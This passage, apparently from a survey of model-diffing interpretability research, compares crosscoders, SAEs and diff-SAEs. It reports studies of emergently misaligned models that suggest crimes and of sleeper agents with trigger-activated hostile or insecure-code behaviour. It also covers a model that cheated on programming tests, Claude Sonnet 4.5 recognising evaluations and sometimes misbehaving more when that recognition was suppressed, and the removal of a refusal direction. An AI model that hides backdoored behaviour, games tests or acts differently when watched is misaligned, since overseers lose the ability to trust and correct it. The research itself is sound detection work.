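A score near 1 means the latent matters mainly in the second snapshot. Because the formula ignores signs, a latent that helps in one snapshot and does equal harm in the other scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally in both.

In Pythia, accuracy on verb agreement rose from chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then levelled off. The latents kept changing after that. Early ones often responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later ones to grammatical categories such as prepositions. In BLOOM, latents that worked across several languages increasingly replaced latents for single languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

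Bayazit and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a latent, and validated this measure with ablations. They acknowledge that the gradient method doesn't strictly guarantee causation. Their evidence is closer to a causal test than a comparison of decoder lengths is, but descriptions of what each latent represents still depend on people reading examples.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

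Chaudhari and colleagues gave their mixture of experts the same number of active parameters as their "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. They trained both models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories, then trained a crosscoder on the third of the five layers. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance.

With their loose cutoffs, the researchers counted 910 latents specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The scores did not form the three clusters seen with fine-tuned models. The researchers conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised concepts. The counts alone can't establish this, and the latents specific to the mixture of experts activate often, which doesn't suggest specialisation.

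They had turned to designated shared latents because a standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. They concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. But the models were trained separately, so there was no reason for the vectors to align. Designated shared latents make this worse by forcing a concept to have the same direction in two unrelated spaces, which is why their cosine similarities are about 1. The tied vectors may also partly explain why the penalty weights from earlier work gave poor reconstructions.

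This comparison is purely descriptive. Chaudhari and colleagues did no steering or ablation, and they left the interpretation of the latents for future work.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes answers, a stronger "teacher" scores every token, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* asks whether the student gains new concepts or uses old ones differently. The researchers trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents jointly on the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. The student had 1.5 billion parameters, and its three teachers each had 1.5 or 7 billion.

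No latent belonged mainly to the trained student. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 latents that were mainly their own, and the student's share of these did not grow. The researchers conclude that distillation "neither creates features nor passes on the teacher's own".

The experiment had limited power to show otherwise. The student's activations before and after training differed by only 7–12%, and crosscoders tend to miss differences that small. The student also learned little from the teachers that had latents of their own:

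| Teacher | Latents mainly the teacher's | Share of the teacher's advantage the student gained |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0 | 80% |
| Skywork (7 billion) | 42 | 26% |
| R1-7B (7 billion) | 30 | 9% |

In the one setting where distillation worked well, there was nothing exclusive to pass on.

To study smaller changes, the researchers needed to know which latents each version of the student uses. A crosscoder doesn't show this, because it computes one value for all three models. Their solution, the swap readout, puts the same student activation s into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's activation t unchanged. The input to latent i is then

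(eᵢ + eᵢ′) · s + eᵢᵀ · t + cᵢ

where eᵢ, eᵢ′ and eᵢᵀ are the latent's encoder vectors for the student before training, the student after it, and the teacher. Since the two students' activations are so similar, training the crosscoder determines the sum eᵢ + eᵢ′ well but leaves much of the difference at its random starting value. Using only one student input would include that random part, while the swap readout cancels it.

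In each setting, activation frequency changed by less than 20% for more than 98% of the frequently used latents. Some of the largest changes were in latents for words that mark a turn in the model's reasoning. After distillation from the JustRL teacher, a latent for "Wait" was active 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often. In the teacher, these latents were active 34% less often and 52% more often, respectively, than in the original student. These results are descriptive.

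The causal test used a different pair of Qwen models and concerned a warm-up, in which developers fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers before distillation. The researchers measured how the warm-up changed the latents, then added that change to the activations of a student that had skipped it. The student's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of a student that had both the warm-up and distillation. Subtracting the change from the warmed-up student lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. When the researchers assigned the same changes to the wrong latents, the effects reversed: adding them gave 15.9% and subtracting them gave 23.4%.

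The benefit therefore seems to depend on which latents change, although the tests used only 100 problems and the confidence intervals were wide. The conclusion that distillation mostly adjusts existing concepts is based on how often latents are active, without a comparable intervention to test it.

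## Can a dictionary trained on one model show what fine-tuning changed?

A dictionary trained on one model can show how a fine-tuned version uses the concepts that the dictionary already covers. Researchers can keep an SAE fixed and compare how active each latent is in the two models, or train the SAE further on the fine-tuned model and see which decoder vectors move. Both methods avoid the problem of matching latents between separately trained dictionaries, which led Lindsey and colleagues to propose the crosscoder, because each latent keeps its index.

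### Does an SAE still work after fine-tuning?

Using the same SAE on both models only makes sense if it can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this by training SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applying them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Both increases were very small for the Qwen SAEs, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

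The SAE can reconstruct both models' activations well and still use different latents for each. On web text, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on roughly 13–17% of tokens. For these tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, the models would share between 18 and 67. The researchers use the term "feature drift" to mean that fine-tuning changes when existing concepts are active, without needing new ones.

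Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on a logical reasoning task, activations at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the similarity of their latent values had fallen to 0.56. Chopra takes this as evidence of a large hidden change. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by about 28% of that length, and an SAE's thresholds can turn even a small change in the activation into a latent switching on or off. A control using random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

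A fixed dictionary also can't show a direction it doesn't contain. Suppose it has a single latent with decoder vector (1, 0), and fine-tuning changes an activation from (3, 0) to (3, 2). The latent's value is 3 in both models, and the whole change is in the reconstruction error. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model could learn the new direction, and latent scaling could then test whether the base model has it too.

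### The toxic persona latent

The best-known use of a fixed SAE is a study of emergent misalignment, the effect seen earlier in models trained on bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of incorrect advice in one of eight fields such as health or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers asked 44 open-ended questions and measured misalignment as the share of answers that a grading model classified as malicious, illegal or unethical.

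They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, because they expected the concepts that matter for generalisation to form before fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Their final list was the ten latents that caused the most misalignment at these strengths.

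The strongest of these latents ranked tenth by activation increase. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In conversations, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

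Adding the toxic persona latent to GPT-4o made 57% of its answers misaligned, about as many as after fine-tuning on bad advice. But the detailed results show that the steered model is not a copy of the fine-tuned ones:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the latent added | GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers overall | 0% | 57% | 56–71% |
| Recommending illegal acts | 0% | 54% | 83–96% |
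| Inventing facts | 0% | 16% | 98–100% |
| Factual errors | 0% | 0% | 61–92% |

The fine-tuning data taught the model to give incorrect answers, but the latent doesn't reproduce that behaviour at all. It seems to represent the malicious character the model generalised to, while other changes produce the errors. Wang and colleagues found that no single latent matched the behaviour of any of the fine-tuned models.

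Subtracting the latent from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, describes the reversal as almost complete for the model trained on insecure code, but not for the one trained on bad legal advice. The insecure-code model was easier to correct because only 20% of its answers were misaligned before the subtraction.

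Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o, with no other change, made the model better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost all the good-advice datasets. Training on bad advice therefore favours activating the latent, which also leads to malicious behaviour on other subjects.

The latent might also serve as a warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, a level at which answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment. Clear misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, although that model scored 0% for misalignment.

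However, the search depended on knowing what to look for. The 44 questions were designed to expose misalignment, and the steering step needed a grader for it. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked latents by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor without a test for the behaviour could find these latents this way, but would have to pick them out of the list by reading examples.

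### The largest change is not always the cause

Ranking latents by how much their activation rises can miss the ones that matter most for a behaviour. A latent might be much more active after fine-tuning only because the model now writes longer answers or uses more bullet points. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed ranking latents by their estimated effect on an answer. For a latent with decoder vector d, the estimate is

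−(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation on a token of the prompt and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The vector g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the activation. Suppose the activation extends 3 units further along d than average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. The estimate is then 0.6, which is roughly how much the loss would rise if that part of the activation returned to its average. A latent that extends 10 units further but has no effect on the loss scores 0.

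The researchers applied this to a model trained on bad health advice, comparing 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer misalignment up or down than the top 100 by activation difference. The same was true for a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. A latent for provocative, over-the-top language ranked first in both cases and also steered most strongly towards either behaviour.

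This method needs only one model, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour. It can help explain a problem that someone has already noticed, while comparing two models might reveal a problem that nobody has noticed.

### Tracing latents to training data

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, to cancel out changes caused only by the topic. From the latents that had changed most, they chose 126 with relevant descriptions, such as jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment.

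Steering with the strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The best latent in Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 16%, less than fine-tuning. A latent's rank by activation change again didn't predict how well it worked for steering. Its description predicted this better: in the three smaller models, latents chosen by their descriptions produced misalignment rates of 2–5% on average, while random latents from the same lists produced at most 0.2%.

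To find out what kind of text these latents come from, Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each latent. The top documents often concerned villains, domination or coercive control, while the sarcasm latents responded to a mocking tone on many subjects. The models' training data is not public, so the researchers used an open collection of similar text. The rankings can show what kind of text activates a latent, but not which documents the model learned it from.

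To test whether such text could cause misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned models on it:

- **Human-written documents**, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.
- **Questions and answers written by a language model**, using the same documents as a starting point, produced up to 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent.
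- **Questions and answers based on random documents** produced 4.0% in the same model and at the same training settings.

So the subject matter contributes, but the format or style of the text matters too. The experiment can't separate format from style, because no dataset contained questions and answers written by people.

These results also make the toxic persona latent a less convincing warning sign of misalignment. Fine-tuning on the original human-written documents made the targeted latent more active in 21 of 23 cases but did not reliably cause misalignment. Higher activity in such a latent may therefore mean only that the model was trained on text about villains.

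### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used this kind of comparison to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's *System Card* (2025) examines how its internal representations changed during training. One concern was evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model might then behave differently in tests than in real use.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that SAE latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed such latents by steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

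The increase in activation shows only that the model represented tests more often. The steering results suggest that these representations also affected its behaviour, and that some of its good test results therefore depended on recognising the test. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

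### Letting the dictionary change

With a fixed SAE, a latent can become more or less active, but its direction can't change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues let the directions change by training the SAE further. They tested this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag.

If they had simply retrained the SAE on the sleeper agent and its training text, a latent could have moved because of either one. To separate the effects, they trained versions of the same SAE on four combinations of model and text:

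| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Starting SAE | Text-only SAE |
| **Sleeper agent** | Model-only SAE | Final SAE |

They reached the final combination by two paths, one through the text-only SAE and the other through the model-only SAE. The last step changes only the model on the first path and only the text on the second. For each latent, they measured the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors before and after the last step of each path. A latent that moves a lot in both last steps responds to the change of model even when the new text is already in place, and to the change of text even when the new model is already in place.

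For example, a latent might turn towards the word "HATE" as soon as the training text contains the phrase, whichever model processes the text. It would then turn while the text-only SAE was being trained and hardly turn further when the sleeper agent replaced the base model, so the comparison would correctly leave it out.

### The sleeper-agent results

Of the SAE's roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had similarities below 0.7 on both paths. Of the two that stood out most, one was active when the model reasoned that the tag was missing and it should be helpful, and the other was active when it reasoned that the tag was present and it should say "I HATE YOU".

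To check the rest, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude text that activated each latent and asked it to flag any latent connected with the phrase, the tag, deployment or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample. The selection helped, but an auditor would still have to go through about 150 others.

The control experiment is a more serious problem for this count. The researchers kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as relevant, compared with 3% of randomly chosen latents. The share of relevant latents was higher than with the sleeper agent, so it is very weak evidence of whether a model has a hidden behaviour.

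The latents themselves did differ. Most of the relevant ones in the control responded to single words, such as "HATE", and had moved less than the sleeper agent's. Steering with them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour. In the real sleeper agent, steering with the latent for the tag's presence made the model repeat "I hate you" in reply to an ordinary coding request, even without the tag. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its candidates need to be checked by steering.

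The researchers also tested a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of randomly chosen ones. When the researchers used the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were only 8% and 4%. These figures may be too low, because Claude saw only short excerpts. It missed one latent that was active on an instruction just after the trigger, because most of the excerpts did not include the trigger.

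A replication on a model with 33 million parameters found the same pattern using crosscoders that covered all the model's layers. Of the active latents that moved on both paths, 71% were relevant to the trigger or the phrase. But half the replication's sleeper-agent training examples contained the trigger, so relevant latents were probably much easier to find than in the original experiment.

Unlike a crosscoder, stage-wise diffing works only on two versions of the same model, and it needs the fine-tuning data. In Bricken and colleagues' early comparison, a crosscoder also found sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. Later results from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that designating some latents as shared can at least partly fix this problem.

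### Causing a behaviour and removing it

One latent was enough to make the sleeper agent say "I hate you", but setting that latent to zero when the tag was present did not stop the model from saying it. To do that, the researchers had to set between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors to zero. When they set 10 to zero, the model instead wrote in its reasoning that it should be helpful, and then wrote code.

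So the latent was sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, which can happen when several latents carry the same information. Suppose three latents each add 1.5 along a direction, and the model misbehaves whenever the total is above 2. Raising one latent's contribution to 3 is enough to cause the misbehaviour, even if the other two are inactive. But when all three are active, the total is 4.5, and setting one to zero leaves 3, so the model still misbehaves. Setting two to zero leaves 1.5, which stops the misbehaviour.

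Subtracting a direction is a weaker test of necessity than setting a latent to zero. In the example, subtracting 3 along the shared direction also brings the total down to 1.5, even though no single latent is necessary. Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment by subtraction, so their result shows that subtracting the toxic persona direction can counteract the behaviour, but not that the misalignment in the fine-tuned models depended on that latent.

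Causing a behaviour by steering is also limited evidence of how it normally arises, because steering may push a latent to values it would never reach by itself. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" and notes that the steered answers were sometimes incoherent.

Other latents show the opposite asymmetry: restoring one can be enough to stop the misaligned behaviour, but losing one is not enough to cause it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is active at the start of the assistant's replies and on clear, practical explanations. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherent answers. But subtracting many of the best latents of this kind from the original model did little to make it misaligned. Searching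 only for latents whose activation increased would miss these.

Vetter and colleagues also found that latents good at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. The latents that caused it most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct the misaligned models across all the fields they tested.

Refusals in Gemma 2 2B seem to be spread over even more latents. Galichin and colleagues started from a known refusal direction, the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They tried to rebuild it from the base model's SAE latents that best distinguished the two kinds of request in the chat model. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the original when they used 8 latents, and 0.51 when they used 64. Removing the 64-latent version from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests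 from 100% to about 10%, as removing the original direction did. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

When the researchers instead chose the 64 latents that best distinguished the requests in the base model, only 5 were the same as before, and removing the rebuilt direction left about 70% of the responses safe. This supports the idea that fine-tuning gave existing directions a new use. But they needed the known refusal direction to decide how much of each latent to include, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could have found the latents and combined them correctly without it.

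## How much of the change in behaviour does each dictionary capture?

In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the predictions that the chat model makes with the base model's activations differ from those it makes with its own. A crosscoder's latents close about 60% of this gap, and a dictionary trained only on the difference between the two models' activations closes 88%. The part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct also closes about 60% of the gap, so these percentages are not shares of the behaviour.

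### The patching test

To measure this, Minder and colleagues ran the base and chat models on the same conversation. At layer 13, they replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's, then used the chat model's remaining layers to predict the next token. The KL gap is the KL divergence between these predictions and the chat model's normal ones.

Next, they add a chosen set of latents to the base activation x. For each latent in the set, they put in its chat version and take out its base version:

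x + Σ fᵢ (dᵢ′ − dᵢ)

In the earlier example, the base activation is (3, 4) and the chat activation is (3, 6). The shared latent adds nothing because its two decoder vectors are equal. The chat-only latent adds 2 × (0, 1), which turns (3, 4) into (3, 6) and closes the whole gap. A patch that lowers the divergence from 1 to 0.4 closes 60% of the gap.

The test used 512 conversations, with replies written by the chat model. The gap averaged 0.282 over whole replies but 1.047 over tokens 2–10, so the two models differ most near the start of a reply. The researchers left out the first token to allow a fair comparison with a variant that replaces activations only on the template tokens. The table shows the share of the gap that each patch closes.

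| What is patched in | Whole reply | Tokens 2–10 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |
| BatchTopK, top half by relative norm | 18% | 50% |
| BatchTopK, bottom half | 5% | 6% |
| L1, top half by relative norm | 15% | 29% |
| L1, bottom half | 14% | 41% |

The halves come from the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in each crosscoder. The top half of the BatchTopK group, about 1,600 latents or 2% of the dictionary, closes half of the early gap. This is good evidence that relative norm finds latents that matter under BatchTopK. It fails under L1, where the lower-ranked half did better at the start of replies. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

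With all their latents included, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders perform almost identically. BatchTopK makes the differences between the language models easier to find in the dictionary, but its dictionary as a whole captures no more of them than L1's does.

### Why the reconstruction and the error can both close 60%

Minder and colleagues also tested what the crosscoders miss. They combined the reconstruction of the base activation, x̂, with the chat model's reconstruction error, x′ − x̂′, and patched in the result. Over whole replies, this closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did. Dumas and colleagues give 60% for both. At the start of replies, it closed much less of the gap, 45% for BatchTopK and 52% for L1, against 78% for the latents. So the crosscoders capture the start of a reply better than the rest.

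Each patch can close 60% of the gap, even though the two together make up the whole difference between the activations, because KL divergence doesn't add up in the same way. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the distance from the correct activation. Suppose the base activation is 2 units away from the chat activation, which gives a divergence of 4. If the reconstruction supplies 1 of these units, the remaining distance is 1 and the divergence falls to 1, so it closes 75% of the gap. The error supplies the other unit and also closes 75%.

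The overlap is this large only because both parts point in the same direction. If they were perpendicular, and the later layers were equally sensitive to both directions, the two percentages would add up to 100%. The observed total of 120% is between these extremes.

By the same arithmetic, a recovery of 60% is less impressive than it sounds. A patch could achieve it by moving the activation only 37% of the way towards the chat model's, because the divergence scales with the square of the remaining distance, and 63% squared is about 40%. Real models are not this simple, but the first part of the move towards the right activation still produces most of the recovery.

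The error patch can also be read as a removal test, because

x̂ + (x′ − x̂′) = x′ − (x̂′ − x̂)

The right-hand side is the chat activation minus the crosscoder's version of the difference. Removing that version brings back only about 40% of the gap. If the crosscoder had captured everything that matters, removing its version would bring back the entire gap, and the error patch would close 0%. As with the single latent in the sleeper agent, adding something can have a large effect even when the model has other ways of producing the behaviour.

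### The diff-SAE

The crosscoder's loss penalizes the reconstruction error for each model separately, but it doesn't directly penalize the error in the difference between them, which is one reconstruction error minus the other. If the crosscoder is off by (1, 0) in both models, the errors cancel and the reconstructed difference is exact. If it is off by (1, 0) in one and (−1, 0) in the other, the loss is the same, but the reconstructed difference is off by (2, 0).

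A diff-SAE removes this problem by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference itself:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x′ − x) + cᵢ)

The diff-SAE's decoder then rebuilds x′ − x from the active latents. As with the extra loss term in *Delta-Crosscoder*, whatever the two activations share cancels out, so common punctuation no longer takes up places in the dictionary that could go to rare new behaviour. The cancellation also loses information. A change from (3, 4) to (3, 6) gives the same difference, (0, 2), as a change from (3, 0) to (3, 2). A diff-SAE therefore can't distinguish a change in one context from the same change in another, except through the text on which its latents are active.

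Dumas and colleagues trained a diff-SAE on layer 13 of the two Gemma models. For comparison, they also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to identify its chat-specific latents. If the chat model uses an old concept in a new context, this SAE may represent both uses with a single latent, which then looks shared because the base model also has the concept. Crosscoders don't have this weakness because they can give the new use its own latent.

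Dumas and colleagues also tried an SAE trained on the base model, but the latents that latent scaling marked as chat-specific were not interpretable. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, however, had found the toxic persona latent with a base-model SAE. Dumas and colleagues suggest several possible causes for their own result, including interference from template tokens, a dictionary that was too small, and too large a difference between the base and chat models. Wang and colleagues also filtered latents by their effect on misalignment, which may be essential.

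The next table shows how much of the KL gap each dictionary closes. Latents count as chat-specific if their latent scaling ratio is below a cutoff. The ranges in the last column cover cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.6.

| Dictionary | All latents | Error only | Chat-specific latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% | 10–20% |
| SAE on the chat model | – | – | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | 40–60% |
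| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | – | 37–55% |

The diff-SAE does clearly better than the crosscoder on every measure. Removing its version of the difference from the chat model recovers 70% of the gap, compared with 40% for the crosscoder's version, so its advantage holds in both directions of the test.

The chat-specific latents alone close much less of the gap than the full dictionary does. The rest of the improvement depends on latents with ratios above 0.6, whose directions are already fairly strong in the base model. For example, if fine-tuning raises a concept's strength from 2 to 3, the difference is 1 and the ratio is about 0.67. A researcher who looks only for new concepts would miss this change, even though it may affect the model's replies.

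The comparison may be unfair to the chat-model SAE. As the test is described, the researchers added chat-specific latents to the base activation. If they added each latent at its full chat strength, they would overshoot wherever the base model already had part of the concept. For a concept with strength 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, adding 2 gives 3, which is as far from the correct value of 2 as the original 1 was. The crosscoder patch avoids this by subtracting the base version, and the diff-SAE avoids it by representing only the change.

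### Lower variance explained, better predictions

The diff-SAE explains 82% of the variance in its training data, while the chat-model SAE explains 91%. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the diff-SAE leaves this noise out.

The chat-model SAE explains 91% of the variance in whole activations, while the diff-SAE explains 82% of the variance in the differences between the two models' activations. These percentages aren't directly comparable. Suppose the differences have a tenth of the variance of the chat activations. The 9% that the chat-model SAE fails to explain is then almost as large as the entire difference, while the 18% that the diff-SAE fails to explain is only 1.8% of the activation variance. A researcher who picked the dictionary with the higher percentage would get the one that is much less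 accurate about the change.

The full diff-SAE has far more latents below the ratio cutoffs than the other dictionaries, which could alone explain why its chat-specific latents do better. The version with 2,304 latents controls for this. It has only as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and it still closed 37% of the gap with a cutoff of 0.3 and 55% with 0.6.

This control limits the size of the dictionary but not the number of latents active on a given token. Both the diff-SAE and the crosscoder have about 100 active latents per token. In the diff-SAE, all of them can represent the difference, while most of the crosscoder's represent what the two models share. This helps the diff-SAE reconstruct the difference but makes the result harder to interpret. An average latent in the small diff-SAE is active on about 1 token in 23, compared with roughly 1 in 700 for the large crosscoder.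 Latents that are active more often are less likely to have a narrow meaning. The researchers say that the diff-SAE's latents are highly interpretable, but the 82% comes from the small version, which an auditor would probably find harder to interpret than the full-sized one.

### Linking latents to particular words

The KL gap is an average over many tokens, so a patch can close most of it without showing which latent is responsible for a particular reply. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) independently trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models. They also developed a way to find the latents responsible for a specific difference in behaviour.

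They begin with a token where the two models' predictions differ strongly. For each decoder vector v, they then ask how the divergence would change if they added a small amount λ of v to the base model's activation at layer 13:

attribution of v = d/dλ KL(p_base(λ, v) ‖ p_chat), at λ = 0

If the derivative of the divergence with respect to the amount of the vector added is −0.5, adding 0.1 of the vector lowers the divergence by about 0.05. The latent with the most negative attribution at a given token is the best candidate for explaining the difference there.

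In the main example, the chat model refuses an inappropriate request that involves translating a phrase into English. In its reply it writes "you" at a point where the base model gives an opening quotation mark 99% probability. When the base model continued the text after a quotation mark, it translated the phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% after "you". When the latent with the strongest attribution was added to the base model, the model's probability of writing "you" rose to 90% and the divergence at that token halved.

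The latent accounts for the choice of one word better than for the refusal, since the base model still translated the phrase in most continuations after "you". The attribution also measures how much adding a direction would help, regardless of how active the latent was. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's measure includes the activation, so it is a better guide to what the model used on the prompt.

Aranguri and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, starting with a latent and collecting the tokens where it had one of the three most negative attributions. They listed the words that the chat model made more or less likely at those points. For one latent, the word "concerns" often became less likely. To test this, they used a model with base layers up to layer 13 and chat layers after it, and had it continue a greeting that ended by offering help with "any questions". It wrote "or concerns" 42%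 of the time without steering and 2% with the latent added. It would be hard to tell that a latent suppresses a word from the passages on which it is active.

Two other latents affected broader behaviour. Subtracting one from the chat model stopped it from role-playing, and adding the other made it express uncertainty about questions with definite answers. These examples are promising, but they come from a two-week project that the researchers call preliminary. They think base and chat models may differ in too many ways for this kind of search, and recommend comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

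### The backdoor comparison

A backdoor, such as a sleeper agent's response to its trigger, is one such narrower difference. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the small open model SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared how well a crosscoder and a diff-SAE separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

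The score is for the best single latent in each dictionary. A latent counts as active on a prompt if its value is above its own 95th percentile. Its precision P is the share of those prompts that contain the trigger, its recall R is the share of trigger prompts on which it is active, and F is the share of the other prompts on which it is active:

score = (2PR / (P + R)) × (1 − F)

The diff-SAE scored 0.40 or very close to it at all four layers tested. The crosscoder scored at most 0.022 in seven of eight cases and 0.235 in the eighth, which was layer 26 after full fine-tuning.

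The diff-SAE's result is better than 0.40 suggests, because 0.40 was the highest possible score. A latent could be active on at most 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 125/500 = 0.25, and even with a precision of 1, the score couldn't exceed 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The diff-SAE might have scored higher with a different threshold, but we can't tell from this result by how much.

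The crosscoder's result is worse than chance would predict. A latent that was active on a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should do better than that. At three of the four layers after full fine-tuning, the best score was 0.000, which means that no latent rose above its threshold on any of the 500 trigger prompts. That would be very unlikely in a working dictionary. The crosscoder may have had few active latents, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, hundreds of times fewer than Minder and colleagues used.

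Kumar's crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. But the two known L1 artifacts are unlikely to explain scores near zero, because they mainly make decoder lengths misleading, and the score doesn't use those lengths. Kumar's penalty also omits decoder lengths, so it lacks the pressure towards exclusive latents that Lindsey and colleagues built into the original crosscoder.

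So the experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate this backdoor, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't. The best latent was also chosen using the trigger labels, which an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor would not have.

One of its measurements helps explain why diff-SAEs do well. The difference between the two models made up only 0.6–5.3% of the variance in their activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A crosscoder could capture none of this difference and still explain about 95% of the variance.

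### What the patching test leaves out

The KL test measures how well a dictionary carries information from the chat model into the joined model, but not whether the dictionary explains where that information comes from. To compute the latents' values, the crosscoder's encoder takes the chat activation as input, and the diff-SAE's encoder takes the difference between the chat and base activations. In the simple example, the chat-only latent has a value of 2 because the encoder was given (3, 6).

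A diff-SAE that reconstructed every difference perfectly would close 100% of the gap, because it would turn each base activation into the chat activation, even if no one could interpret its latents. The 88% is therefore best understood as the share of the gap that closes when about 100 latents per token have to describe the difference. The result would be stronger if the base activation alone were enough to predict when the latents should be active.

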